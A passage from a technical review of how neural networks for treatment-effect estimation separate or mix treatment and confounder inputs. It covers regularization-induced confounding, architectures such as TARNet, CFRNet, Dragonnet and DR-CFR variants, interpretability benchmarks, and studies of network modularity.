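We could still learn something from the traces about how the network handles different confounders, but that depends heavily on the threshold, which the thesis doesn't state. In a fully connected network, every input has a weight into every first-layer unit, so with a threshold of zero nearly every active unit would belong to every pathway. For example, if a unit computes ReLU(W₁ + 0.4W₂) and both inputs are positive, raising W₁ by 1 raises the unit's output by 1, while raising W₂ by 1 raises it by 0.4. The unit would belong only to W₁'s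 pathway at a threshold of 0.5, but to both pathways at 0.3.

The overlap also needs a baseline. Two traces that each picked 20% of the units at random would have a Jaccard index of about 0.11, and two that each picked 60% would have an index of about 0.43. Low overlap may therefore just mean that the traces are narrow. Traces through untrained networks would give a more realistic baseline than random picks, but the thesis has none.

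Even a well-calibrated trace records only that activations changed. Changes in two units can cancel at the head and leave the prediction unchanged, which is one reason to use stronger intervention tests. Conan acknowledges the related problem that patching can put a network into internal states it never reaches on real data.

### Repeating the study

Conan lists a single random seed for training and reports no repeated runs. The 95% confidence intervals in the ablation chart reflect only the sampling of subjects for one trained network. They don't show how much the results would vary if the network were retrained from different starting weights, which could put W₁ in different units and change the overlaps.

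It is also unclear which network produced which result. For the first experiment, the appendix describes five shared layers of 100 units but then says ten layers of 30 worked best, so the top 10% of a layer could mean ten units or three. The table of probe scores, however, covers nine layers. For the finer ablation, the text gives a band width of 20%, but the caption gives 5%.

The third experiment supposedly reuses the network from the first, which had ten covariates and a true effect of 2. But the introduction to the third experiment refers to the network from the second, and its example trace is labeled as no-effect data. The appendix has six traces, which also matches the no-effect data's six covariates. The thesis links to a code repository and names the scripts, which might resolve these conflicts.

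Conan posted the thesis in May 2025 and has not revised it. No replication or direct follow-up seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest later work is *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026), which looks for circuits in networks that compress and then reconstruct data. It argues that interpretability methods developed on images fail on tabular data, but it doesn't study treatments and confounders.

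The experiment that would test the optimistic view has not yet been done, though it would take little compute. One would feed the treatment, A, into the first layer alongside the covariates, so that training could either mix them or keep them apart. One could then train the network from many random seeds, on data with and without an interaction, and compare the traces from A and from each confounder with those in untrained copies.

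## The case for building the separation in

Conan's network kept the treatment out of the shared layers by design, and most networks built to estimate effects do something similar. The argument for fixing some pathways before training is that ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions of the outcome. A network trained that way can give the treatment too little weight among the other inputs, or attribute the confounders' effects to the treatment.

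Giving the treatment its own part of the network is easy, because the analyst knows which input it is. Some designs also try to separate the covariates by causal role. The analyst usually doesn't know those roles, so the network has to learn which covariates belong in which part, and it may put some in the wrong one.

### How ordinary training can go wrong

Take a randomized treatment with a small effect, Y = 0.2A + 3W, where half the subjects have A = 1, half have W = 1, and the two are unrelated. Suppose that training minimizes the squared error plus 0.1 times the absolute size of each weight, a common form of regularization. With a and w as the fitted weights, the quantity to minimize is

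$$0.25(a - 0.2)^2 + 0.25(w - 3)^2 + 0.1\,(|a| + |w|)$$

The minimum is at w = 2.8 and a = 0, so the covariate keeps most of its weight while the treatment's weight falls to zero. Dropping the treatment adds only 0.01 to the squared error, less than half a percent of the variance in Y, so an analyst who watched only the prediction error would hardly notice. This is a realistic worry because treatments are often one input among dozens, with small effects compared with those of age or previous illness.

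The other failure occurs only when there is a confounder. In the running example, Y = 2A + 3W, and subjects with W = 1 are much more likely to get the treatment. This time the penalty is 0.1w² and applies only to the confounder's weight. The best fit is w = 1.85 and a = 2.69. Shrinking w makes the predictions worse, but raising a partly compensates because most treated subjects have W = 1. The fitted model still accounts for 96% of the variance in Y, but it overstates the treatment effect by about a third.

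Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*, named this regularization-induced confounding. With a single confounder, the bias is

$$s \times \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + v} \times \beta_W$$

Here s is the difference in average W between treated and untreated subjects (0.6), λ is the strength of the penalty (0.1), v is the variance of W within each group (0.16), and β_W is the confounder's true coefficient (3). The product is 0.69. Randomization would make s zero and remove the bias. An infinitely strong penalty would bring back the plain comparison of the two groups, 3.8. (The general formula in the paper has the same ingredients but a minus sign in front, which looks like a slip, since the bias in the paper's own simulations is positive.)

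Extending the penalty to the treatment's weight gives a = 1.75, so the estimate is now too low. Hahn and colleagues object that the size of the bias depends on coefficients the analyst doesn't know. They don't object to all bias, since some bias can reduce the overall error.

One simulation used 1,000 data sets of 1,000 subjects each, with a true effect of 0.1, one confounder and 50 other covariates, nearly all irrelevant. Ordinary least squares had a bias of 0.001, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 96% of the time. With a standard shrinkage method, the bias was 0.048 and the intervals contained the true effect 35% of the time. Omitting the confounder would have given a bias of 0.07, so shrinkage undid about two thirds of the adjustment. It also made the intervals less than half as wide, so the biased estimates looked more precise.

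The same thing happens in flexible models. Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017), in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*, studied sums of decision trees, with a penalty on complicated trees. In their example, doctors prescribe a heart drug when one blood pressure reading exceeds another. Approximating that rule takes many splits on the two readings, but a single split on the treatment can replace most of them. They designed the example to be hard for trees and note that other models might do better on it. But they argue that any method with meaningful regularization is open to similar effects, and neural networks normally have plenty of it.

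Their remedy has two parts. They add an estimate of the propensity score to the inputs, so that the model has a cheap way to represent the confounding. They also write the outcome as the sum of a baseline function of the covariates and the treatment times an effect function, and shrink the effect function harder. This is the form m(W) + A t(W) from earlier, with separate trees for m and t. In one set of simulations, with 250 subjects, a nonlinear baseline and a constant effect of 3, the typical (root mean squared) error in the average effect was:

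| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Treatment as one more covariate | 0.84 |
| The same, with the propensity score added | 0.54 |
| Separate models for treated and untreated subjects | 1.48 |
| Separate baseline and effect functions, with the propensity score | 0.26 |

The third row is a useful warning, although it comes from trees rather than networks. Complete separation by treatment group did worse than no separation, because each model is trained on only part of the data and nothing keeps the difference between the models small.

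### Networks that treat the treatment differently

The network equivalents of the first and third rows go by the names S-learner (a single network with A among its inputs) and T-learner (two networks, one per treatment group). TARNet is a compromise. Shalit, Johansson and Sontag introduced it in *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016). Write X for all the covariates together, since not all of them need be confounders. Shared layers turn X into a list of activations Φ(X), and two heads sit on top, h₁ for treated subjects and h₀ for untreated ones. The loss is the ordinary prediction error, with each subject's outcome compared with the output of the matching head:

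$$L_{\text{outcome}} = \text{mean of } \big(Y - h_A(\Phi(X))\big)^2$$

The estimated effect for a subject is h₁(Φ(X)) − h₀(Φ(X)). The treatment now selects a head instead of being an activation, so a penalty on weights can't delete it. Still, no particular set of units represents the effect, because it is the difference between two heads that each also represent the baseline.

Separate heads don't remove regularization-induced confounding. Suppose, in the running example, that the shared layers pass W on unchanged and each head is a straight line in W, fitted by minimizing its own group's mean squared error plus 0.1 times the squared slope. Both slopes shrink from 3 to 1.85, and the average difference between the heads is 2.69, the same as before.

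CFRNet, from the same paper, adds a penalty when the shared activations have different distributions in the two groups:

$$L = L_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha \,\text{disc}\big(\Phi(X)\mid A=1,\; \Phi(X)\mid A=0\big)$$

where disc is a measure of the distance between two distributions. The justification is a bound on the error for the outcomes that nobody observed. If u is the share of treated subjects and E₁ and E₀ are the errors on the observed outcomes of treated and untreated subjects, then

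$$E_{\text{unobserved}} \le (1-u)E_1 + uE_0 + B \times \text{disc}$$

for some constant B. The bound assumes that Φ is invertible, meaning that it loses no information about X, and the penalty pushes against that assumption. In the running example, W is the only covariate and 80% of treated subjects have W = 1, against 20% of untreated ones. The two groups' activations can match perfectly only if Φ carries nothing about W. The heads would then predict 4.4 and 0.6, and the estimate would be back at 3.8.

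Dragonnet, by Shi, Blei and Veitch, does nearly the opposite. *Adapting Neural Networks for the Estimation of Treatment Effects*, their 2019 paper, keeps the two outcome heads and adds a third that predicts the treatment from the shared activations:

$$L = L_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha L_{\text{propensity}}$$

Dragonnet trains its shared layers to predict who got the treatment, whereas CFRNet adds a penalty when the treatment can be predicted from its shared layers. Adjusting for the propensity score alone is enough to remove the confounding that the covariates can explain, so Dragonnet's shared layers can drop information that predicts only the outcome.

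Shi, Blei and Veitch report that Dragonnet exploits this property. They also tried targeted regularization, which trains the TMLE correction together with the network. They tested both versions on IHDP, a benchmark that combines real covariates from a trial of home visits to premature infants with simulated outcomes. The estimated average effect on held-out data was off by 0.21 without targeted regularization and 0.20 with it.

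Curth and van der Schaar proposed two more elaborate designs in 2021. SNet has five sub-networks, one each for confounders, covariates that affect only the treatment, covariates that affect both potential outcomes, covariates that affect only Y(0), and covariates that affect only Y(1). Its loss adds an overlap penalty to the outcome and propensity errors to discourage any covariate from feeding more than one sub-network. FlexTENet, from *On Inductive Biases for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2021), has both shared units and private units for each potential outcome in every layer, so training determines, within limits, how much the two outcomes share. Its loss is the outcome error plus a penalty on redundancy between the shared and private parts. FlexTENet becomes a T-learner if all the shared layers shrink, and TARNet if the lower layers keep only shared units and the upper layers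 only private ones.

### Sorting the covariates by role

*Learning Decomposed Representation for Counterfactual Inference* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) divides a patient's covariates into three groups. Instruments, such as which doctor is in charge, affect only the treatment. Confounders, such as age, affect both the treatment and the outcome. Adjustment variables, such as certain genes, affect only the outcome. I(X), C(X) and D(X) denote the parts of the network meant for these three groups, respectively.

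Sorting covariates could help because adjusting for instruments is harmful. If a doctor prescribes the drug to nearly everyone, adjusting for the choice of doctor pushes that doctor's patients' propensity scores toward 1 and inflates the weights of the few who go untreated, even though the choice of doctor explains nothing about the outcome.

DR-CFR, which Hassanpour and Greiner introduced in 2020, was the first widely used network of this kind. It predicts the treatment from I and C, predicts the outcome from C and D, and penalizes any difference in D between the treatment groups:

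$$L = L_{\text{outcome}}(C, D) + \alpha L_{\text{treatment}}(I, C) + \beta\,\text{disc}(D \mid A=1,\; D \mid A=0)$$

(It also reweights subjects to make the groups more comparable.) Wu and colleagues point out that a network can satisfy all of this without sorting the covariates. If C contains every covariate while I and D are empty, C predicts both the treatment and the outcome, and an empty D is trivially the same in both groups.

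Their own network, DeR-CFR, starts from three propositions about independence:

1. Adjustment variables are independent of the treatment.
2. Controlling for the confounders makes them independent of the treatment as well.
3. Once the confounders are independent of the treatment, instruments are independent of the outcome among subjects with the same treatment.

Each part then gets one term that keeps foreign information out and another that pulls its own information in:

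| Part | Keeps other information out | Pulls its own information in |
|---|---|---|
| D | Penalty if D differs between treatment groups | Error in predicting Y from D |
| I | Penalty if, within a treatment group, I differs between subjects with Y = 1 and Y = 0 | Error in predicting A from I |
| C | Overlap penalty | Error in predicting Y from C and D |

To put the second proposition into effect, DeR-CFR learns a weight for each subject so that C has the same distribution in both treatment groups. It uses these weights in the terms for I and in the prediction of Y. Training alternates between the subjects' weights and the network's. The total loss is

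$$L = L_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha L_D + \beta L_I + \gamma L_{\text{balance}} + \mu L_{\text{overlap}} + \lambda L_{\text{size}}$$

where the last term limits the size of the network's weights. To calculate the overlap, Wu and colleagues multiply a sub-network's weight matrices together and average the result for each covariate. This gives a list of contributions, one per covariate. The penalty is the sum of the products of these lists for each pair of parts, so it is large when the same covariate contributes to two of them.

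An empty I or D no longer works, because each has something to predict. But the third proposition doesn't hold in general when the weights balance only C. Suppose I and C are independent coin flips, the outcome Y equals C, and the chance of treatment is 0.1 if both are 0, 0.5 if exactly one is 1, and 0.9 if both are 1. Weight each subject by the inverse of the chance of their treatment given C, which balances C exactly. Among treated subjects, the weighted share with Y = 1 is still 44% when I = 1 and 68% when I = 0. A subject treated despite having I = 0 probably had C = 1, so I still helps predict the outcome. The loss would therefore penalize the correct I(X) in this example. Weights that also depended on I would remove the problem, but the balance term doesn't require them.

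Later designs concentrate on making the parts independent of one another. According to Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Disentangled Representations for Counterfactual Regression via Mutual Information Minimization*, earlier methods, DR-CFR among them, fail to obtain independent factors. Their network, MIM-DRCFR, replaces three fully separate sub-networks with a shared base and three layers on top. To DR-CFR's three terms it adds an estimate of the mutual information between each pair of parts, which is zero when they are independent:

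$$L = L_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha L_{\text{treatment}} + \beta\,\text{disc}(D) + \gamma\,\big[\text{MI}(I,C) + \text{MI}(C,D) + \text{MI}(D,I)\big] + \lambda L_{\text{size}}$$

On the easier version of IHDP, the error in estimated individual effects fell from 0.64 for DR-CFR to 0.38. An alternative with an overlap penalty on the weights had an error of 0.54.

Identifying the effect doesn't require independent factors, although Cheng and colleagues call them a necessary condition. Under ignorability and positivity, an analyst can identify the effect without sorting the covariates, as in the running example, where comparing subjects with the same W was enough. Independence also doesn't determine which role each factor plays. If the covariates are independent normal variables with equal variance, rotating them gives new mixtures that are also independent, and each mixture may combine instruments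 with confounders.

SD², from Li, Gong and Yao (2024), in *Self-Distilled Disentangled Learning for Counterfactual Prediction*, avoids estimating mutual information, which is unreliable for long lists of activations. It predicts the treatment from I, from C, and from both together, and it predicts the outcome from C, from D, and from a deeper network that also uses the treatment. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha L_{\text{treatment}} + \beta\,\text{disc}(D) + \gamma L_{\text{agreement}} + \delta L_{\text{size}}$$

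where L_outcome weights subjects as DR-CFR does, and the agreement term rewards the small predictors for matching the true values, the deeper predictors and each other.

The derivation makes the doubtful assumption that C and D share no information once Y is known. If C and D are independent coin flips and Y = C + D, then among subjects with Y = 1, C is 1 exactly when D is 0. The predictions would also agree if both parts carried the same mixture of covariates. So the loss doesn't guarantee that the network sorts the covariates correctly, even if it improves the estimates.

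### What the sorted parts contain

In all these networks, the wiring determines which outputs each part can feed into. In DeR-CFR, for example, I(X) can't feed into the outcome heads. But every part receives every covariate, and only the losses discourage a confounder from ending up in I(X). Researchers therefore have to check which covariates each part uses, and they can do this with simulated data because each covariate's role is known.

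Wu and colleagues generated 3,000 subjects with 16 instruments, 16 confounders, 16 adjustment variables and two pure noise variables. They measured each covariate's average contribution to each part of DeR-CFR and DR-CFR, using the same products of weights as in the overlap penalty. In their charts, the correct 16 covariates stand out in each part of DeR-CFR but not in DR-CFR. Li and colleagues made the same comparison between SD² and DR-CFR on smaller problems, such as one with four instruments, four confounders and two adjustment variables, and the newer network, SD², again separated the covariates better.

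Both papers show these weights only as charts, and the comparison somewhat favors DeR-CFR, because its training directly penalizes overlap in the charted quantity and DR-CFR's does not. But any division of the covariates into separate parts would lower the penalty, so finding the *right* covariates in each part is still informative. The published formula also averages the weights without taking absolute values, so a covariate with weights of 1 and −1 into two units of a part has an average of zero, even though the part contains information about it. Finally, the product of the weight matrices ignores the nonlinear functions between layers.

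A second check doesn't depend on weights. Wu and colleagues estimated lower and upper bounds on the mutual information that each part shares with the treatment and the outcome:

| Part | DR-CFR, treatment | DR-CFR, outcome | DeR-CFR, treatment | DeR-CFR, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.027–0.047 | 0.016–0.015 | 0.199–0.387 | 0.001–0.082 |
| C | 0.016–0.212 | 0.014–0.200 | 0.373–0.456 | 0.360–0.444 |
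| D | 0.000–0.000 | 0.000–0.000 | 0.044–0.211 | 0.249–0.415 |

DeR-CFR's parts mostly look as intended. I is informative about the treatment but hardly at all about the outcome, and C is informative about both. D is meant to hold only adjustment variables, which carry no information about the treatment, but the estimate of D's information about the treatment is at least 0.044. D apparently also contains some instruments or confounders.

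DR-CFR's D contains almost no information, as expected from the argument about trivial solutions. Its C also appears incomplete, since it shares at most 0.200 with the outcome, while all the covariates together share at least 0.337. The network may have lost much of what predicts the outcome, or the estimates may be poor. One lower bound is higher than its upper bound, so I wouldn't read much into small differences. The table also covers only one setting and doesn't report the spread across repeated runs.

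### Good estimates without correct sorting

Most papers judge these networks by their errors in estimating effects, usually for individuals, but these errors are a poor guide to whether a network sorts covariates. In the setting just described, DeR-CFR had the same errors in the average effect as CFRNet with one choice of distance measure, which is not designed to sort covariates. Both had errors of 0.011 on the training data and 0.028 on held-out data. DeR-CFR had a lower held-out error on individual effects (0.485 against 0.553), which may be due to sorting or to any of its other additions.

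Wu and colleagues found that changing the strength of the terms for I and for balance had no obvious effect on accuracy, though they consider both terms essential for identifying the confounders. An analyst who tuned the network for accuracy could switch these terms off without noticing.

On one simulated problem, SD² had an error of 0.010 in the average effect. Replacing its separation terms with the mutual information estimator that MIM-DRCFR uses raised the error to 0.514, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that mutual information is hard to estimate. However, removing the terms that separate C from I and D, without replacing them, gave an error of 0.513, while a plain baseline network had an error of 0.037. Something in the rest of SD² evidently works badly without those terms. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the estimator in general, or about whether separation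 produced the good result.

Nor do built-in pathways always improve the estimates. Chauhan, Molaei and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial De-confounding in Individualised Treatment Effects Estimation*, compared many of these designs on two problems. One was a simulation with 3,000 subjects and 25 covariates, ten of them confounders. The other was IHDP, which has 747 subjects and only partly satisfies positivity. The held-out errors in individual effects were:

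| Network | Simulation | IHDP |
|---|---|---|
| S-learner | 0.48 | 2.83 |
| T-learner | 2.52 | 1.37 |
| TARNet | 0.58 | 1.09 |
| CFRNet | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| Dragonnet | 0.53 | 1.11 |
| FlexTENet | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| DR-CFR with an overlap penalty | 0.47 | 1.19 |
| SNet | 0.41 | 1.40 |

The S-learner, where the treatment is just another input, performed about as well as the sorting version of DR-CFR on the simulation but was by far the worst on IHDP. SNet was the best on the simulation but worse than plain TARNet on IHDP. Chauhan and colleagues attribute SNet's result on IHDP to the small data set, since simpler networks tend to do better on small data sets. So the worry about the treatment being drowned out is justified on some data, but the table doesn't show that more separation is generally better.

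### Which covariates change the effect

A different test is whether a network has learned why some people benefit more than others. Effect modifiers (often called "predictive" covariates in medical papers) change the treatment's effect, while prognostic covariates predict the outcome equally with or without treatment. A network that confuses the two might recommend a drug for people who would have recovered anyway.

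Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, simulated treatments and outcomes using real covariates from four data sets, which covered gene expression in cancer patients, twin births, news articles and a data analysis competition. A random fifth of the covariates were prognostic, another fifth affected only Y(0), and another fifth affected only Y(1). The last two groups were therefore the effect modifiers.

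They trained six kinds of network with similar capacity. Four were the S-learner, the T-learner, TARNet and CFRNet. The other two, the X-learner and the DR-learner, first estimate the missing outcomes or correct for them, then train a network on the effect itself. To see which covariates each estimated effect depended on, Crabbé and colleagues used integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. The score is the effect modifiers' share of the total:

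$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{modifiers}} |a_i|}{\sum_{\text{all } i} |a_i|}$$

where aᵢ is the contribution of covariate i. A perfect network would score 1. One whose estimate depended equally on every covariate would score about 0.4, because two fifths of them are effect modifiers.

When treatment was randomized, every network scored higher as the effect modifiers got stronger. The S-learner did substantially worse than the others, which scored close to each other. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that this is because the S-learner can represent differences in benefit only through interactions with the treatment input, while the others have a separate part for each treatment group or model the effect directly. This is probably the best evidence that building the treatment separately into a network helps it learn the right structure. The other networks' similar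 scores also suggest that the exact form of the separation matters less.

Yet when the effect modifiers were weak, the S-learner had the smallest error in individual effects. True effects were then close to zero, so a network that predicted almost no effect for anyone scored well on accuracy. Making the outcomes less linear lowered all the networks' scores but did not change their ranking.

In the last experiment, Crabbé and colleagues varied both the strength of the confounding and what drove it. At zero strength, everyone had a 50% chance of treatment. Scores generally fell as treatment became more predictable, but by different amounts:

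| What drove treatment | Fall in the score | Effect of CFRNet's balance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The expected benefit | Largest | Sometimes a very large further fall, and worse effect estimates |
| The prognostic covariates | Smallest | No visible fall, but considerably worse effect estimates |
| An irrelevant covariate | In between | No visible fall |

When doctors treat the patients who will benefit most, the effect modifiers vary less within each treatment group, so the network has less to learn from. The same loss of variation explains the second row, since prognostic covariates that vary less are harder to mistake for effect modifiers. The last column supports the concern about CFRNet. If a covariate matters for both the treatment and the effect, a penalty that hides it from the heads removes information they need. The paper gives these results in charts, not tables, and its main text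 compares all three kinds of confounding only on the news data.

Like LIME, integrated gradients can't distinguish between networks that compute the same function. A high score therefore shows that the estimated effect depends on the right covariates, but not that the network processes them through a separate pathway. The benchmark also doesn't include DR-CFR or its successors, though Crabbé and colleagues suggest extending it to more methods.

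### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer designs also sort covariates by role, but they don't settle whether the sorting is right. *Deep Disentangled Representation Network for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) again divides covariates into instruments, confounders and adjustment variables, and repeats the criticism that an earlier method can't guarantee accurate sorting. *Disentangled Double Machine Learning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) combines a sorting network with double machine learning, which removes whatever the covariates predict from both the treatment and the outcome, then relates what is left of the two. This addresses the bias from regularization, but the method still relies on ignorability, since no arrangement of sub-networks can supply a confounder that is missing from the data. Whether a single data set can determine the roles is a separate problem, discussed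 later.

Many methods still struggle to distinguish effect modifiers from prognostic covariates, the difficulty that Crabbé and colleagues measured. Wüthrich and Hothorn (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Marginal and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, review studies that found this problem, particularly with small samples, weak interactions or strong prognostic effects. They propose a statistical model for randomized trials rather than a neural network. The model represents a covariate's prognostic and effect-modifying roles explicitly, through its correlation with the outcome in each treatment group, so an analyst can estimate and test each role without searching for it inside a trained model. In a trial with 72 anorexia patients, they found evidence that weight before treatment changed the benefit of two therapies, but no evidence that it was prognostic.

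## The case that training often mixes inputs

Most networks have no built-in division between their inputs. After training, some process different inputs or tasks in separate parts, while others process them in the same units. Several groups have measured this, and theorists have begun to work out what it depends on. None of them studied treatments and confounders, so applying their results to effect estimation is an inference.

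### Clusters in the weights

An early approach looked only at the weights. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a graph. The nodes are the units, including the inputs and outputs, and the strength of each link is the absolute size of the weight. The aim is to divide the nodes into k clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The normalized cut, or n-cut, measures how well a division does this:

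$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{cut}(X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here cut(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the links that leave cluster i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the link strengths of every node in the cluster. A lower score means a cleaner division. Trying every division would take too long, so the method uses spectral clustering, which places strongly linked nodes near each other and then groups nearby nodes.

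The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and classified small images of digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), or animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The researchers pruned 90% of the weights, meaning that they set them to zero in a last phase of training, and looked for four clusters. Any network with a few large weights and many zeros will cluster to some extent, so they compared each network with 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. They trained ten networks for each entry in the table:

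| Data | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | The same, trained with dropout | Average n-cut without dropout | Average n-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 9 | 2.06 | 2.00 |

Dropout sets random activations to zero during training. Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without it were less clustered than any of their shuffled copies.

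Even when trained networks are more clustered than their shuffled copies, the difference is small. With four clusters, an n-cut of 1.88 means about 47% of the link strength attached to an average cluster leads out of it, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. The paper describes the trained networks as still rather monolithic. Clusters also needn't correspond to anything meaningful in the data. Ten networks that memorized arbitrary labels for 3,000 images of random noise were all more clustered than their shuffled copies, and had the same average n-cut as the Fashion-MNIST networks.

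*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), which superseded the earlier paper, used 12 clusters and fewer shuffles, and tested more kinds of network. Six large image classifiers trained by other researchers were each more clustered than nearly all of their shuffled copies. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 usually wasn't, unless its training combined dropout with pruning. In the small feed-forward networks, penalties on weight size reduced clustering relative to the shuffled copies.

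One experiment by Filan and colleagues comes fairly close to the case of a treatment and a confounder. They placed two narrow images side by side and trained networks to output the last digit of the sum of the two class numbers. A network could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. Relative to their shuffles, these networks were more clustered than networks trained on pairs from the same class, where either half gives the answer, but they were no more clustered in absolute terms. Filan and colleagues also found that adding a penalty on poor clustering produced cleaner clusters with little loss of accuracy, so ordinary training had produced less separation than was possible.

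Another weakness of the n-cut here is that a low value shows that a network has clusters but not what they do. The split and mixed networks from earlier sections both compute 2A + 3W. The best division of the split network into two clusters has an n-cut of 0.70 and puts A and its hidden unit in one cluster and everything else in the other. The best division of the mixed network has an only slightly worse n-cut of 0.72, but it puts A and W in the same cluster.

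### A mask for each function

Csordás and colleagues tied groups of weights to particular functions, using the learned masks described earlier. Their algorithm gives every weight a number l, which sets the probability σ(l) of keeping that weight, initially 0.9. On each training step, the algorithm keeps or drops weights with these probabilities, measures the error on the chosen function, and adjusts the l's to reduce that error plus a penalty proportional to their sum, which favors dropping weights. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. It can't rescale a weight, since that might create a function the network never had.

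They used these masks to test whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses the same weights when it performs the same function twice.

For the first question, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input to select the operation. Both operations used the same input and output units. The two masks shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers, so there was some specialization. When they ran a feed-forward network with only its addition weights and set the operation input to multiplication, it tended to add anyway. A recurrent network tended to produce invalid answers in the same test, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

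In the experiment with two pairs of numbers, described earlier, every network learned addition twice, even though one set of addition weights could have served both pairs. The two sets of weights were even more cleanly separated in a recurrent network than in the feed-forward one. Removing the recurrent network's weights for the first pair cut its accuracy on that pair to 2% and left its accuracy on the second at 100%.

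So ordinary training doesn't always mix inputs, and it can separate functions that would work better with shared weights. Sharing depended mainly on where the inputs and outputs were, so if this pattern carries over, A and W should share weights mostly in the later layers.

### When an efficient code keeps variables apart

These measurements don't explain why variables separate in one network and mix in another. Dorrell and colleagues derive an exact answer for a simple case. A linear layer receives several variables, which they call sources, and a linear readout has to reconstruct every source perfectly from the layer's activations. No activation may be negative. Among all the codes that achieve this, they look for the one that minimizes

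$$\text{mean of } \sum_j z_j^2 \;+\; \lambda \times (\text{sum of squared weights})$$

where zⱼ is the activation of unit j. They had brains in mind, where firing can't be negative and costs energy. ReLU units and weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) play similar roles in artificial networks.

For intuition, suppose a unit computes w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b, where the constant b must be large enough to keep the output from going negative across the data. If both terms can reach their lowest values together, b must equal b₁ + b₂, the sum of the constants that two separate units would need. The mixed unit then uses more energy, because (b₁ + b₂)² is larger than b₁² + b₂². If the two lowest values never occur together, a smaller constant is enough, and mixing may use less energy.

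For two sources, let s̄₁ and s̄₂ be their deviations from their means, c their covariance, and m₁ and m₂ the distances from each mean to the nearer end of that source's range. (One first flips the sign of a source, if necessary, so that the nearer end is its minimum.) The optimal code gives each source its own units if and only if, for all nonzero weights w₁ and w₂,

$$\big(\min(w_1 \bar s_1 + w_2 \bar s_2)\big)^2 + 2 w_1 w_2 c \;>\; w_1^2 m_1^2 + w_2^2 m_2^2$$

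The minimum is over the data points. λ doesn't appear in the condition, so how strongly large weights are penalized doesn't affect whether the optimal code is fully separate. The condition always holds if every combination of the sources' extreme values occurs in the data. The sources don't have to be statistically independent, which is the point of the paper's title.

Dorrell and colleagues then tested whether the same pattern appears in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, the input was a grid of 81 pixels with one pixel on. A network with 25 hidden ReLU units had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. When the data included all 81 combinations of region and position, the hidden units divided cleanly into those for region and those for position. Removing one combination from a corner of the 9-by-9 table of regions and positions did not change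 this, but removing more made the units increasingly mixed. Removing combinations along the diagonal, or making region and position correlated without removing any, had much less effect. Autoencoders (networks that reconstruct their own inputs) and recurrent networks showed similar trends.

The units in the pixel experiment stayed mixed without the ReLU and the penalties on weights and activations, even though region and position were independent. This matters for effect estimation because ordinary training commonly uses weight decay but much less commonly penalizes activations.

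### Confounding and missing combinations

Under the range condition, the correlation that confounding creates between A and W isn't enough to cause mixing. In the running example, all four combinations of A and W occur (with 400, 100, 100 and 400 subjects), so a code that has to preserve both variables should give them separate units.

The energy costs show how this works. Separate units for A and W, each with a weight of 1, have average squared activations of 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 1.0. The cheapest mixed unit with weights of the same size is A − W + 1, which is one of the two units in the mixed network. It needs the constant 1 because of the 100 untreated subjects with W = 1, for whom A − W is −1. Its average squared activation is

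$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.2$$

so splitting it into two units saves energy. Stronger confounding narrows the gap without closing it. With 490, 10, 10 and 490 subjects in the four groups, the mixed unit costs 1.02, still slightly more than 1.0.

Now suppose that positivity fails because everyone with W = 1 gets the treatment. The 100 untreated subjects with W = 1 become treated ones, and A − W is never negative. The mixed unit can drop its constant and is active only for the 100 treated subjects with W = 0:

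| Data | Two separate units | One mixed unit |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| No untreated subjects with W = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

(The 0.9 comes from using 1 − A instead of A, since fewer subjects are untreated.) The mixed unit can't represent both variables by itself, but adding a second unit for W is enough, because A is the sum of the two. The total activity of this code is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The code needs larger weights, so λ affects how much mixing is optimal, but the theorem implies that some mixing is optimal at any λ.

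A missing combination doesn't always have this effect. If 800 of the 1,000 subjects were treated and had W = 0, and the other two groups had 100 each, mixing would have no advantage. The range condition also differs from positivity, which requires both treated and untreated subjects at every value of the confounder. For separation, it is enough that both occur at the extremes. If W is age, and doctors treat every 50-year-old but only some of the youngest and oldest patients, positivity fails but the optimal code still keeps age and treatment separate.

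Near-violations of positivity might also cause mixing. In one of Dorrell and colleagues' examples, the data include all four corners of a square, but one corner has a probability of only 0.01. The code kept the two variables separate when reconstruction errors were penalized heavily, but under a lighter penalty, mixing them lowered the total loss even though the rare point was reconstructed badly. A network trained on data with very few untreated patients in some group could mix treatment and confounder for the same reason.

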